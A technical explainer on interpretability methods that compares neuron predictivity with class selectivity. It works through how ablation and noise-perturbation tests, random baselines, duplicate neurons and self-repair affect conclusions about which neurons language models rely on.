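The random models have learned nothing, yet their best neurons score above 50% on all five two-class tasks. This may be partly because the score is a maximum over many attempts.

If a neuron's predictions are no better than coin tosses, its accuracy on 100 examples with equally common classes has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 5 points. Taking the larger of accuracy and 1 − accuracy raises the expected score to 54%, because an accuracy below 50% is counted as equally far above it. Taking the best of 127 independent tokens raises it to about 64%. Averaging over five runs makes the score steadier but doesn't bring it back towards 50%, because each of the five scores is already too high. Choosing the best of thousands of neurons raises the score a little further.

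A larger development set reduces the effect. With SST-2's 13,470 examples, the standard deviation of a coin-tossing neuron's accuracy is 0.43 points. Its expected score after choosing the best token is about 51.2%, and the best of 36,864 such neurons would score about 51.6%. Real tokens and neurons are correlated, so there are fewer independent attempts and choosing the best raises the score less. Chance could explain part of the random model's 52.8% on SST-2, but not much of the 58.0% on IMDB or the 62.7% on AG News, where the same calculation gives about 52.6% and 51.7%.

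Selection can also pick out relationships that are real but accidental. A random network mixes the words of the input into its activations, and among millions of random mixtures, a few will happen to give high values to words that are more common in sports stories than in business ones. Wang and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that randomly initialised networks can contain predictive subnetworks. Unlike the coin tosses, such a neuron would remain predictive on new examples, so testing the chosen neurons on fresh data removes only the first kind of lift. The random model is therefore a fairer baseline than 50% for measuring what training has added. On SST-2, the top neuron's advantage is 38.8 points over the random model, compared with 41.6 over 50%.

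Chance can't plausibly explain the scores at the very top of the ranking, such as 91.6% on thousands of examples. But further down, two neurons with scores of 51.1% and 51.3% may differ only by chance, so their order means little. Prompt length also affects the scores, because a longer prompt offers more tokens to choose from. Ackermann and Ohmer used 100 tokens, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues used 20.

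The score takes the better direction, so it can never fall below 50%, although a model's accuracy can. This affects a finding by Ackermann and Ohmer, who tested models on adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes) and reported that almost all neurons had a higher predictivity than the model's own accuracy. RoBERTa's accuracy on the three adversarial datasets was 37.2%, 45.1% and 45.3%, so every neuron's predictivity had to be higher, even if the neuron had nothing to do with the task.

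### Two neurons scored both ways

The class selectivity index and predictivity can rank the same neurons in opposite orders. Take two hypothetical neurons, A and B (not those in the earlier toy classifier), and a task with equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

Neuron A has an activation of 1 for 10% of the positive examples and 0 for all other examples. Its class means are 0.1 and 0, so its selectivity is (0.1 − 0)/(0.1 + 0) = 1, the highest possible value. The threshold for predictivity is the neuron's mean activation over all examples, which is 0.05. That threshold classifies all the negatives correctly but only a tenth of the positives, so the neuron's predictivity is 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55.

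Neuron B's activations are normally distributed in each class, with means of 10.5 for positives and 9.5 for negatives and a standard deviation of 0.25. Its selectivity is (10.5 − 9.5)/(10.5 + 9.5) = 0.05. The threshold is 10, which is two standard deviations from each mean. About 97.7% of the examples in each class are on the correct side, so its predictivity is about 0.977. Neuron B therefore ranks below A by selectivity but above it by predictivity.

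Subtracting 9 from all of B's activations moves its class means to 1.5 and 0.5. Selectivity rises tenfold, to 1/2 = 0.5. Predictivity stays the same because the threshold also falls by 9. Subtracting 10 instead would give means of 0.5 and −0.5, so the selectivity index's denominator would be zero, while predictivity would still be 0.977.

The reason for the disagreement is that the two scores compare the difference between the class means with different things. The index divides it by the sum of the means, so a high overall level of activation lowers the score. Predictivity depends on how large the difference is relative to the spread within each class. For two equally common classes with normal distributions and the same standard deviation σ, the threshold lies halfway between the means μ₁ and μ₀, and

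Pred = Φ(|μ₁ − μ₀| / 2σ) = Φ(|*d*′| / 2)

Φ is the same function as in GELU, and *d*′ is the alternative to the index described earlier. If B's standard deviation rose from 0.25 to 1, its predictivity would fall to Φ(0.5) ≈ 0.69, while its selectivity would stay at 0.05.

Predictivity can also underrate neurons that distinguish the classes well. Suppose a third neuron, C, has an activation of 0 for all negatives, 1 for 99% of positives and 200 for the remaining 1%. Any threshold between 0 and 1 would separate the classes perfectly. But the rare large values pull the mean up to 1.495, so the neuron falls below its threshold for 99% of the positives.

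| Neuron | Mean, positives | Mean, negatives | Class selectivity | Predictivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.55 |
| B | 10.5 | 9.5 | 0.05 | 0.977 |
| B minus 9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.977 |
| C | 2.99 | 0 | 1 | 0.505 |

A neuron with low predictivity can still be useful. Ten neurons like A, each active for a different tenth of the positive examples, would together classify every example correctly. Each would have a predictivity of only 0.55 and rank low, but all ten would rank at the top by selectivity. A neuron that is active for a share *f* of the positives and no negatives has a predictivity of 0.5 + *f*/2, provided its activation is constant when it is active. It would need to be active for 83% of the positives to match the best neuron on SST-2, which scores 91.6%.

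This affects how to interpret Wang and colleagues' check on whether their skill neurons merely detect keywords. The top neuron for SST-2 has its highest average activation on words including "starters", "village" and "mafia", and they conclude that it isn't selecting for sentiment words. But a neuron that detects a single keyword could hardly have ranked first, because no one sentiment word appears in most favourable reviews. The evidence is also somewhat mixed. When they compared the neuron's incoming weights with word embeddings, the least similar words included "sham", "bogus" and "uneven", which a critic might well use of a bad film.

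### Correlation in place of a threshold

Zhao, Wang and colleagues replaced the threshold with Pearson's correlation between a neuron's activation on a soft prompt token and a number attached to each example. This number can be a class label, coded as 0 or 1, or the model's loss, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. They tested this on a Qwen 1.5 model with 1.8 billion parameters. Using the loss on arithmetic questions, they found a neuron whose ten lowest activations all came from multiplications in which the last digit alone was enough to pick the right answer from the list.

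They call the method a strict generalisation of the 2022 one, because correlating activations with binary labels also finds neurons that predict the class. The two rankings can still differ. Neuron B has a correlation of 0.894 with the label and a predictivity of 0.977. A neuron that is 1 for 95% of positives and 0 for everything else has a correlation of 0.951 and a predictivity of 0.975, so it would rank above B by correlation but slightly below it by predictivity. As written, the correlation formula also picks the token with the highest correlation before taking the absolute value, so a neuron with a correlation of −0.9 on one token and 0.1 on another would score 0.1. The 2022 score treats both directions alike.

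Qwen's neurons also work differently from RoBERTa's. Each activation is a weighted sum of the inputs multiplied by a second weighted sum that has passed through an activation function similar to GELU. A GELU activation never falls below about −0.17, but this product has no lower limit. The class selectivity index, which Morcos and colleagues designed for activations of zero or more, therefore suits Qwen even less than RoBERTa. Correlation and predictivity don't require positive activations.

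### Outgoing weights

Neither selectivity nor predictivity measures a neuron's effect on the output. Both use only the activation *a*ᵢ, which the network computes before multiplying by the neuron's outgoing weights, Vᵢ. Setting Vᵢ to zero would remove the neuron's contribution to the output but wouldn't change either score on the same prompt. Replacing the threshold with a correlation doesn't solve this, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues leave the causal role of their neurons to future work. Rankings based on a probe's weights have the same limitation, because researchers train the probe to predict labels from activations.

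Wang and colleagues therefore had to test separately whether the model relies on the neurons, by perturbing them in order of predictivity.

Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga measured effects more directly, by shifting one neuron's activation up and down in small steps while a model answered a factual question and recording the probability of the correct answer. For small shifts, the probability usually changed along a nearly straight line, whose slope is the neuron's empirical gradient. They then built classifiers from estimates of these gradients and compared them with classifiers built from activations, as in the 2022 method. In Llama2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, the activation classifiers were 84.9% accurate on news topics and the gradient classifiers were 70.2% accurate. On factual questions in several languages, the gradient classifiers were slightly more accurate, at 63.7%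 compared with 62.2%.

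## How perturbation tests check a ranking

A perturbation test checks whether a model relies on the neurons at the top of a ranking. Researchers disturb those neurons and measure how far performance falls, then do the same to an equal number of neurons chosen at random. If the model relies on the top-ranked neurons, disturbing them should lower performance more than disturbing random ones. The result also depends on how researchers disturb each neuron, whether they disturb neurons one at a time or together, and which random neurons they use for comparison.

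### Comparing two curves

The usual test has five steps:

1. Score the neurons and sort them from highest to lowest.
2. Perturb the first few per cent of the list and record the model's accuracy on test examples.
3. Work down the list in steps, keeping the earlier neurons perturbed, and record the accuracy at each step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the neurons in random order, using several random seeds, and average the results.
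5. Plot both sets of accuracies against the share of neurons perturbed.

A single random order might happen to start with some important neurons, so researchers average over several. Morcos and colleagues used ten random orders in their cumulative ablations, and Wang and colleagues ran five trials. Even with five random orders, ablating neurons by a ranking no better than chance would do more damage than all of them one time in six. It is therefore better evidence if the ranked order does much more damage than the random orders, relative to the spread between them, than if it simply does the most.

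The table gives invented results for a two-class task.

| Neurons perturbed | Accuracy, ranked order | Accuracy, random order | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 10% | 70% | 88% | 18 |
| 20% | 55% | 84% | 29 |
| 30% | 50% | 78% | 28 |

The area between the curves turns the four gaps into one number. Each strip between neighbouring rows has a width of 0.1 and an average height halfway between its two gaps:

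Area = 0.1 × (0 + 18)/2 + 0.1 × (18 + 29)/2 + 0.1 × (29 + 28)/2 = 0.9 + 2.35 + 2.85 = 6.1

Dividing by the total width, 0.3, gives a mean gap of about 20 points.

Wang and colleagues call this area neuronal importance. They also compute it for pairs of tasks, by perturbing neurons in the order of one task's ranking while testing the model on another task. For each tested task, they convert the areas to z-scores, which give each area's distance from the average in standard deviations. The z-scores show which task's ranking lowers accuracy the most, but not by how many points.

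The area between the curves depends on where the test stops. Both curves end at the same point once every neuron has been perturbed, so the gap eventually closes. In the example, it starts to narrow at 30% because the ranked curve has reached chance accuracy (50%) while the random curve is still falling. If the curves cross, the gaps before and after the crossing partly cancel out.

The choice of performance measure matters too, because accuracy changes only when the model's answer changes. In the toy classifier from the first section, ablating neuron B changed the score but not the accuracy. A measure such as the loss, which depends on how strongly the model favours the right answer, would have changed. Morcos and colleagues used the test loss when they ablated single units.

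### What to put in place of the activation

Researchers can disturb a neuron in several ways, which can lead to different conclusions about the same neuron. The table shows six of them applied to the toy classifier, whose score is B + C − D + 0.5. B's activation is 1 for favourable reviews and 0 for unfavourable ones, while D's is always 1.

| Perturbation | New activation | Accuracy with B perturbed | Accuracy with D perturbed |
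|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| Mean | The neuron's average over all reviews: 0.5 for B, 1 for D | 100% | 100% |
| Resampled value | The neuron's activation on a review of the other class | 50% | 100% |
| Optimal constant | The constant that gives the lowest loss | 100% | 100% |
| Fixed noise | The usual activation plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Scaled noise | The usual activation plus noise with the neuron's own standard deviation: 0.5 for B, 0 for D | 92% | 100% |

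Zeroing D removes a constant that the classifier depends on. Fixing D at its mean keeps that constant, so nothing changes. Mean ablation therefore tests whether the model depends on variation in a neuron's activation, while zeroing also tests whether it depends on the average level.

Resampling B disrupts the classifier more than zeroing it, because resampling supplies false evidence instead of removing true evidence. An unfavourable review that receives B's activation from a favourable one scores 0.5 instead of −0.5, so the classifier labels it favourable. D therefore looks more important than B under zeroing but less important under resampling. Researchers often call resampling "resample ablation", although the replacement value varies between inputs.

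Morcos and colleagues warned that fixing a unit at a value it rarely takes could badly damage performance for that reason alone. In their CIFAR-10 networks, they compared fixing units at zero with fixing them at their mean activation, computed separately for each position in a feature map. Zeroing did significantly less damage, so they used it in all their ablation experiments. Zeroing may do less damage because zero is a very common activation in ReLU networks. A feature map that is zero for most images has a small positive mean, and fixing it at that mean gives the next layer, for every image, a weak signal of the pattern the map responds to.

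*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats the choice of replacement constant as a choice of dose. Zero and the mean can be at different distances from a component's normal activations, so they can disturb the model by different amounts. The paper plots the doses from zero ablation and mean ablation and marks the range that is realistic for the model.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether their conclusions depended on setting units to zero. They studied circuits, small sets of units that seem to be responsible for a task, in five language models with up to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks included two-digit addition and multiple-choice science questions. They chose the units using two kinds of attribution score, one based on gradients and the other on backward relevance. After testing the models with the chosen units set to zero, they repeated the tests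 with each unit fixed at its mean over inputs altered to change the right answer.

Li and Subramani's main conclusions held under both zero and mean ablation. For circuits made of single feed-forward neurons, the accuracy drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.86 when gradient-based scores were used and 0.80 when relevance-based scores were used. They also measured how much more accuracy a model lost when they ablated a circuit than when they ablated a random set, as a share of the model's original accuracy. With relevance-based scores, this difference fell noticeably, from 0.48 to 0.39 in one Llama model and from 0.49 to 0.36 in another. The correlations compare whole sets of neurons, so they don't show whether zero and mean ablation would rank individual neurons in the same order.

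### Noise and a neuron's own scale

Wang and colleagues added noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 to every neuron they perturbed. How much this obscures an activation depends on how much the activation normally varies. If a neuron's standard deviation is σ, the correlation between its original and its noisy activation is

1 / √(1 + (0.1/σ)²)

For a neuron with a standard deviation of 0.02, the noise is five times as large as the normal variation, and the correlation is 0.20. For a neuron with a standard deviation of 2.0, the noise is a twentieth of the normal variation, and the correlation is 0.999. The test almost destroys the first neuron's information but barely changes the second's, so the model could depend heavily on the second neuron without the test showing it.

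The noise may also do damage unrelated to lost information. If both neurons have outgoing weights of the same size, noise of 0.1 in either one disturbs the token's vector equally. For the first neuron, this disturbance is far larger than anything it normally contributes. Accuracy could fall because later layers receive unfamiliar input, even if the model makes little use of the neuron.

Scaling the noise to each neuron avoids the first problem. When the noise has the same standard deviation as the neuron's activity, the correlation is 0.71 for both neurons. Morcos and colleagues scaled noise by each unit's variance on the training set, but they weren't testing a ranking. They added the noise to all units at once to see how robust networks are to disturbances in random directions.

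Multiplying all of a neuron's activations by 100 changes neither its predictivity nor its class selectivity index, but it greatly changes the effect of adding noise of a fixed size. If the top neurons in a ranking tend to vary more or less than other neurons, a comparison with random order mixes the effects of ranking and scale. Researchers can check for this by repeating the test with scaled noise, or by drawing the random neurons from those with similar standard deviations.

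### Duplicate neurons

Suppose a model has two neurons, E and F, which both have an activation of 1 for favourable reviews and 0 for unfavourable ones. The model calls a review favourable if either neuron is active. Ablating either neuron alone to zero does not change accuracy, because the other is enough, but ablating both reduces accuracy from 100% to 50%. A researcher who ablates each neuron separately will conclude that neither matters, while one who ablates them cumulatively will see accuracy fall when the second is ablated.

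Duplicates can also widen the gap between ranked and random order. E and F have the same predictivity, so a predictivity ranking places them together, and a cumulative test soon removes both. When the test removes 20% of neurons at random, the chance of removing both is only about 4%, compared with 20% for a particular neuron without a duplicate. Part of a ranking's advantage over random order may therefore come from grouping copies together.

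The opposite can happen when a sparse probe picks only one of several near-duplicate neurons. Perturbing that neuron would leave its copies intact, so the ranking could fail the test even though the model depends on the group.

In the two experiments that started the debate, Morcos and colleagues tested class selectivity by ablating units one at a time, whereas Wang and colleagues perturbed neurons cumulatively. Their results could differ partly because a cumulative test can reveal the importance of neurons that have copies.

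A cumulative test can also miss a difference between networks if it ablates too few units. Morcos and colleagues studied this with dropout, a training method that silences a random share of units at each step. They reasoned that a network that memorises its training examples could withstand dropout by copying information to several units, but would make only as many copies as that dropout share required. They trained small networks on handwritten digits with dropout of 10%, 20% or 30%, using either true labels or random ones that could only be memorised. Both kinds of network lost little training accuracy until the share of ablated units reached the dropout share. Beyond that, the networks trained on random labels lost accuracy much faster.

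Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, reported abrupt failures in 21 language models. They added noise to the embeddings of a short text 100 times and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed on average. Starting from the top, they then set neurons to zero one after another until the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, had risen at least tenfold. When they asked a 70-billion-parameter model for the capital of France, the probability of "Paris" was 0.74 after they had zeroed one neuron, 0.46 after two and 0.000005 after three.

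Qin and colleagues attribute the collapse to the combined loss of the neurons. The figures fit that explanation, but removing neurons in only one order can't rule out that the third neuron would have caused most of the damage by itself. Researchers would have to remove each neuron alone and in pairs to distinguish between these possibilities.

### Self-repair

Later layers can also compensate for a lost component that has no duplicate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated attention layers in a language model and found that another layer often changed its contribution to make up for the loss. They were surprised to find this even in models trained without dropout, which had never run with missing parts during training.

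We therefore need to distinguish a component's direct effect from its total effect. Suppose an attention head directly adds 2.0 to the score of the correct next word. If later layers add 0.8 more than usual when the head is missing, ablating it lowers the score by only 1.2. That drop understates the head's direct effect by 40%.

After an ablation, other components can compensate by supporting the answer more or suppressing it less. *The Hydra Effect* found that late feed-forward layers normally reduce the probability of the model's most likely next word. If ablation makes that word less likely, these layers reduce its probability by less, which makes up for some of the loss. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* describes both kinds of compensation in a well-studied circuit that chooses between two people's names. When researchers remove the heads that normally copy the right name, a backup head becomes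 active and the heads that suppress that name have a weaker effect.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended this work to individual attention heads and to the full range of text used in pre-training. It replaced each head's output with resampled values on the 2% of tokens where the head had the largest direct effect. Self-repair appeared across many later layers in several models, but it was incomplete and noisy, and its size varied between heads. The study traced part of it to a small set of neurons that erase the output of earlier components.

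LayerNorm also contributes to the effect. It rescales each token's vector to a standard size, so when ablation removes part of a vector, the remaining parts become larger.

According to *Explorations of Self-Repair*, self-repair reduces the damage from ablating components that other measures identify as critical. A small drop in performance is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't normally use a component. The self-repair studies discussed here ablated whole layers or attention heads, so they don't show how strongly models compensate for losing single feed-forward neurons. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* questions how much of the apparent compensation is real. It notes that earlier studies mostly looked for compensating components after deletion, and instead measures how effects change with the size of the ablation dose.

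### Choosing a fair random baseline

A ranking that beats random order contains some information about importance, but that information may only be about layers. Suppose a network has 50 units in early layers and 50 in late ones, and ablating a unit lowers accuracy by 1 point if it is early and 0.2 points if it is late. If a ranking lists all the early units first, in arbitrary order, ablating its top ten units lowers accuracy by 10 points. Ablating ten random units lowers accuracy by 6 points on average, because on average half of them are late. The ranking therefore beats random order without distinguishing between units in the same layer. If it listed the late units first, ablating its top ten would lower accuracy by only 2 points, which is less than random order does.

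Morcos and colleagues found that ablations in early layers did more damage than ablations in late layers in all three of their networks. Since class selectivity rises with depth, ablating the most selective neurons first could do less damage than ablating neurons in random order just because the ranking starts with late layers. The most predictive neurons in language models also tend to be in the upper layers. A fairer baseline would ablate the same number of neurons from each layer as the ranking does, but choose them at random within the layer.

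Li and Subramani used a partly matched baseline. For each circuit, they drew random units from outside it, with the same number of attention heads and feed-forward blocks. They defined necessity as

(accuracy with the random set ablated − accuracy with the circuit ablated) / original accuracy

For example, if a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 72% without the random set and to 20% without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is (72 − 20)/80 = 0.65. When a circuit is made of single neurons, all its units are of one type, so the random set matches the circuit's number of neurons but not their layers.

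Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, used a wider set of controls. They looked for "keystone neurons", a tiny group whose removal disables a language model. They gave each model four prompts, on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and a multilingual task. They kept the neurons that were among the most active in their part of the model for all four prompts, then set a growing share of them to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, zeroing 90 neurons reduced accuracy to zero on all four of their benchmarks.

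The table gives two models' percentage accuracy on two of these benchmarks, MMLU (general knowledge) and MATH500 (mathematics). In every test, Ji and colleagues disturbed as many neurons as the model's keystone set contains. For the module-aware test, they drew all the random neurons from one type of weight matrix at a time, so the table gives the range over six types.

| Neurons disturbed | Llama, MMLU | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 |
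|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 49.6 | 75.7 | 74.8 |
| Random | 70.6 | 48.6 | 74.5 | 68.8 |
| Module-aware random | 70.2–71.8 | 45.0–49.8 | 74.0–79.5 | 62.8–76.4 |
| Largest weights | 67.6 | 29.5 | 45.2 | 10.8 |
| Keystone, set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keystone, replaced by another neuron | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Comparison with random neurons can be a weak test of a ranking. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the neurons with the largest weights reduced accuracy on MATH500 to 10.8%, compared with 68.8% for random neurons. A ranking by weight size would therefore pass this test by 58 points, although it uses no information about mathematics or any other task. Removing the keystone neurons reduced accuracy even further, so weight size can't fully explain their effect.

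For the last row, Ji and colleagues replaced each keystone neuron with a random neuron from the same layer and the same type of weight matrix. This disturbs the keystone neurons themselves, and it shows that the collapse doesn't depend on setting them to zero. None of the controls is a matched baseline, which would leave the keystone neurons alone and disturb random neurons with the same mix of layers and matrix types.

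Ji and colleagues also fixed the keystone neurons of the Llama model at their mean activation over a response, or at their activation for the first generated word. Accuracy again fell to zero, so the neurons do more than supply a constant, as D does in the toy classifier. They also disabled random neurons in growing numbers, and had to disable about 10% of the model's neurons before all four accuracies reached zero. This was about 144,000 neurons, 1,600 times as many as in the keystone set.

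MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 25%. A score of zero suggests that the model had stopped producing usable answers, rather than that it had lost the relevant knowledge. Removing the keystone neurons raised perplexity on a collection of web text from 11.8 to 522 in the Llama model, but only from 15.7 to 19.5 in Qwen3-8B, where removing random neurons raised it to 17.2. Even so, Qwen3-8B scored zero on all four benchmarks.

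Shares of neurons are also hard to compare between studies, because studies count neurons differently. Ji and colleagues count every row or column of the weight matrices, including those in attention, which gives 1,245,184 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. Qin and colleagues' figures for Llama-3-8B, a model of the same size, imply about 226 million.

Even a well-matched random baseline can't show that neurons matter for one task in particular. Researchers can test this by perturbing a task's own top units, then other tasks' top units, and comparing how much performance on the task drops. Li and Subramani ran this test on whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks. With gradient-based scores, perturbing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than perturbing other tasks' circuits. With relevance-based scores, the difference was 5.4 points. For single neurons, the differences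 were 29.4 and 26.8 points, respectively. The larger components were often necessary, but mostly for many tasks at once.

### Necessity and sufficiency

The tests described so far check for necessity by removing the top neurons and measuring whether the model can still do the task. A sufficiency test keeps only the top neurons working and checks whether they are enough. A neuron can pass one test and fail the other. In the example above, E and F are each sufficient because the model needs only one of them, but neither is necessary by itself.

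The result of a sufficiency test can depend on what values the researcher gives the other neurons. Suppose only B keeps working in the toy classifier. If the researcher fixes the other neurons at their means, the score becomes B + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = B, and the classifier gets every review right, so B is sufficient. If the researcher sets them to zero instead, the score becomes B + 0.5, which is always positive. The classifier then calls every review favourable, so B is not sufficient.

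Wang and colleagues in effect ran a sufficiency test when they used their ranking to shrink RoBERTa. In the top nine of its 12 layers, they kept the 2% of neurons with the highest predictivity for the task and fixed the rest at their baseline activations. A neuron with a fixed activation always adds the same vector to its layer's output, so they could merge the fixed neurons into the bias and delete their weights. The model kept 66.6% of its parameters and ran about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast.

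Accuracy fell by 0.7 to 6.8 points on six of the seven tasks, with the largest loss on MNLI, and rose by 1 point on AG News. On Tweet, accuracy was 69.0%, compared with 70.0% for the full model and 56.0% for the classifier that used only the top two neurons. The larger group evidently preserves information that the top two neurons don't.

The smaller model's accuracy is limited evidence for the ranking. Its bottom three layers and all its attention modules still worked, and prompt tuning could adapt the prompt to the remaining neurons. Wang and colleagues also compared it only with the full model, not with one that keeps a random 2% of neurons, so the comparison can't show how much of the remaining accuracy comes from choosing neurons by predictivity.

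Necessity tests can also fail when each input depends on different neurons. Li and Subramani selected neurons separately for each example, then kept those selected for at least half of the examples in a task. With gradient-based scores, these shared neurons made up only about 4% of the neurons selected for a typical example. In the task of choosing between two people's names, ablating the shared neurons didn't reduce accuracy at all.

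A related experiment on Gemma-2-2B suggests why. Its units were features that a separate network had learned to extract from the model's activations. Ablating the 256 features shared by at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each example's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats, making the name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. A single ranking for the whole task would miss many of the units that matter for a particular sentence.

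## The direct comparison of predictivity, selectivity and random order

In an appendix to their 2022 paper, Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons of RoBERTa-base by predictivity, by Morcos and colleagues' class selectivity index, and in random order. Working down each list, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to a growing share of the neurons and recorded the prompt-tuned model's accuracy. They did this for all seven tasks, with five trials each.

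Perturbing neurons in descending order of selectivity did no more damage than perturbing them in random order, while descending order of predictivity did more damage on every task. Wang and colleagues give these results only as curves, so readers have to judge the size of the gaps by eye. They call predictivity's advantage significant but report no statistical test. Their error bars show one standard error, and with five trials a 95% confidence interval is about 2.8 times as wide.

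The model, the tasks and the noise were the same for all three orders, so the gaps must come from which neurons came first in each order. This makes the appendix better evidence about the scores than a comparison of two papers on different networks. But the appendix doesn't show why noise in the most predictive neurons does so much harm. Those neurons may carry information that the model uses, but they may also be in sensitive layers or have large outgoing weights.

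### Task specificity

A ranking could also beat random order by picking out neurons that every language task needs, such as neurons that respond to parts of speech. To check this, Wang and colleagues computed Spearman correlations between the predictivity rankings for different tasks. Rankings for tasks of the same type (sentiment, inference or topic) were clearly more alike than those for tasks of different types. The rankings also became more task-specific from the bottom layer to the top.

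They then tested the model on one task while perturbing neurons in the order ranked for another. Accuracy on Tweet, a sentiment task, fell much further with rankings from the two film-review tasks than with those from the topic and inference tasks. The other tasks showed the same pattern.

This comparison is probably the paper's best evidence that predictivity finds neurons that matter for a particular task. All the rankings come from the same score and model, so they should share most of the score's side effects, such as a preference for upper layers. Random order doesn't control for those side effects. Using the same score isn't a perfect control either, because the most predictive neurons for topics and for sentiment could be in different layers.

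Wang and colleagues also used their predictivity ranking to predict whether a soft prompt trained on one task would work on another. An earlier method measured how much the neurons activated by the two prompts overlap. This overlap had a Spearman correlation of 0.53 with how well prompts transferred, averaged across their tasks. When they counted only the top 20% of neurons by predictivity for the target task, the correlation rose to 0.71. They didn't try the top 20% by selectivity or a random 20%, so we don't know whether another choice of neurons would have raised the correlation as much.

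### Adapters, BitFit and pruning

Wang and colleagues found their skill neurons with soft prompts and tested them in a model that used those prompts, so the neurons might have mattered only to the prompts. To rule this out, they also trained RoBERTa-base on the same tasks with adapter-based tuning, which inserts small trainable modules into the layers, and separately with BitFit, which trains only the biases. Both methods leave the incoming and outgoing weights of every feed-forward neuron unchanged.

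They perturbed the neurons in these models in the order they had obtained from prompt tuning. Perturbing the most predictive neurons again did more damage than perturbing random ones, and using a ranking from a similar task again did more damage than using one from a different task. So the neurons' importance doesn't depend on the soft prompts. But the test can't rule out explanations based on the neurons' layers or outgoing weights, because each neuron has the same layer and outgoing weights in all three versions of the model.

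In the pruning experiment, only the top 2% of neurons in the top nine layers, about 550 of 27,648, could still respond to the input. The table gives percentage accuracies with standard deviations over five trials. The last column repeats, for comparison, the accuracy of the single most predictive neuron in the unpruned model, or of the best pair for Tweet and MNLI.

| Task | Full model | Pruned model | Change | Top neuron or pair |
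|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.8 ± 0.5 | 89.3 ± 2.0 | −2.5 | 91.6 |
| IMDB | 91.6 ± 0.5 | 87.6 ± 3.0 | −4.0 | 92.0 |
| Tweet | 70.0 ± 0.2 | 69.0 ± 0.9 | −1.0 | 56.0 |
| MNLI | 76.8 ± 1.8 | 70.0 ± 1.1 | −6.8 | 74.7 |
| QNLI | 85.7 ± 0.7 | 81.0 ± 1.0 | −4.7 | 86.0 |
| AG News | 98.8 ± 0.1 | 99.8 ± 0.1 | +1.0 | 98.9 |
| DBpedia | 99.7 ± 0.1 | 99.0 ± 0.1 | −0.7 | 99.8 |

Pruning reduces performance only slightly on Tweet and the topic tasks, but more on the inference tasks. On SST-2 and IMDB, the pruned models also vary much more between trials than the full model.

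On five of the seven tasks, the pruned model is less accurate than one or two neurons were in the full model, even though it keeps those neurons. The comparison is rough, because predictivity was measured on development examples and Wang and colleagues may have tested the pruned models on others. But it suggests that the top neurons predict the label so well partly because less predictive neurons feed into them. If so, a neuron that ranks low by predictivity can still be necessary for the task.

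### Does the definition of selectivity explain the conflict?

Wang and colleagues conclude that, apart from the experimental set-ups, the main difference between their work and that of Morcos and colleagues is how each defines selectivity. The evidence so far covers three of the four combinations of network and score:

| Network | Ranked by class selectivity | Ranked by predictivity |
|---|---|---|
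| Image classifiers (2018) | Selective units matter no more than unselective ones | Not tested |
| RoBERTa-base (2022) | No more damage than random order | More damage than random order |

The bottom row shows that the choice of score matters in RoBERTa-base. The definition can explain the whole conflict only if predictivity also finds important units in image classifiers, which neither group tested.

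Morcos and colleagues' experiments with mutual information come closest to such a test, and they count against the explanation. Mutual information, like predictivity, doesn't depend on a unit's overall level of activation. The two scores are also linked. If a neuron predicts one of two equally common classes with accuracy *p*, its activation carries at least

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

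bits of information about the class. A neuron that is right 91.6% of the time, like the best one on SST-2, carries at least 0.58 bits out of a possible 1. A ranking by mutual information should therefore place highly predictive neurons near the top. Yet in the image classifiers, mutual information was generally a poor guide to the effect of ablation, apart from some relationship in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 networks.

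This doesn't settle the matter, because mutual information also gives high scores to neurons that a single threshold would classify badly, and these might have hidden a relationship between predictivity and importance. The image classifiers also had 10 or 1,000 classes, whereas the formula above and the predictivity score are for two. Still, replacing the class selectivity index with a better measure of information didn't reverse the 2018 result. The conflict may therefore come as much from differences in the networks and the tests as from the choice of measure. Morcos and colleagues zeroed units one at a time, while Wang and colleagues added noise to many at once.

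### What the design leaves open

The comparison in the appendix may have been unfair to the selectivity ranking. RoBERTa uses GELU, which can output negative values, and the selectivity index is unreliable when class means are negative. A neuron with two negative means could predict the label very well and still be among the last that Wang and colleagues perturbed. If this affected many neurons, the selectivity order would have been partly arbitrary, and perturbing neurons in an arbitrary order should do about as much damage as perturbing them in a random one.

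The appendix doesn't explain how Wang and colleagues handled negative means. They may have clipped them, used absolute values or applied the formula unchanged, and anyone repeating the experiment should check the released code. It also doesn't specify which tokens they used for the index. Predictivity uses each neuron's best prompt token, so if they averaged activations for the index, the two rankings use different tokens as well as different formulas.

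The unscaled noise raises a different problem. It hides more of the information in some neurons than in others, and it also disturbs the model directly. Adding independent noise to *n* neurons in one layer changes a token's vector by a random amount with a typical length of

0.1 × √(|V₁|² + |V₂|² + … + |Vₙ|²)

where |Vᵢ| is the length of neuron *i*'s row of outgoing weights. If every row has a length of 1, any 100 neurons disturb the vector by about 1, whether or not they are predictive. A set of neurons with rows of length 2 disturbs it by about 2.

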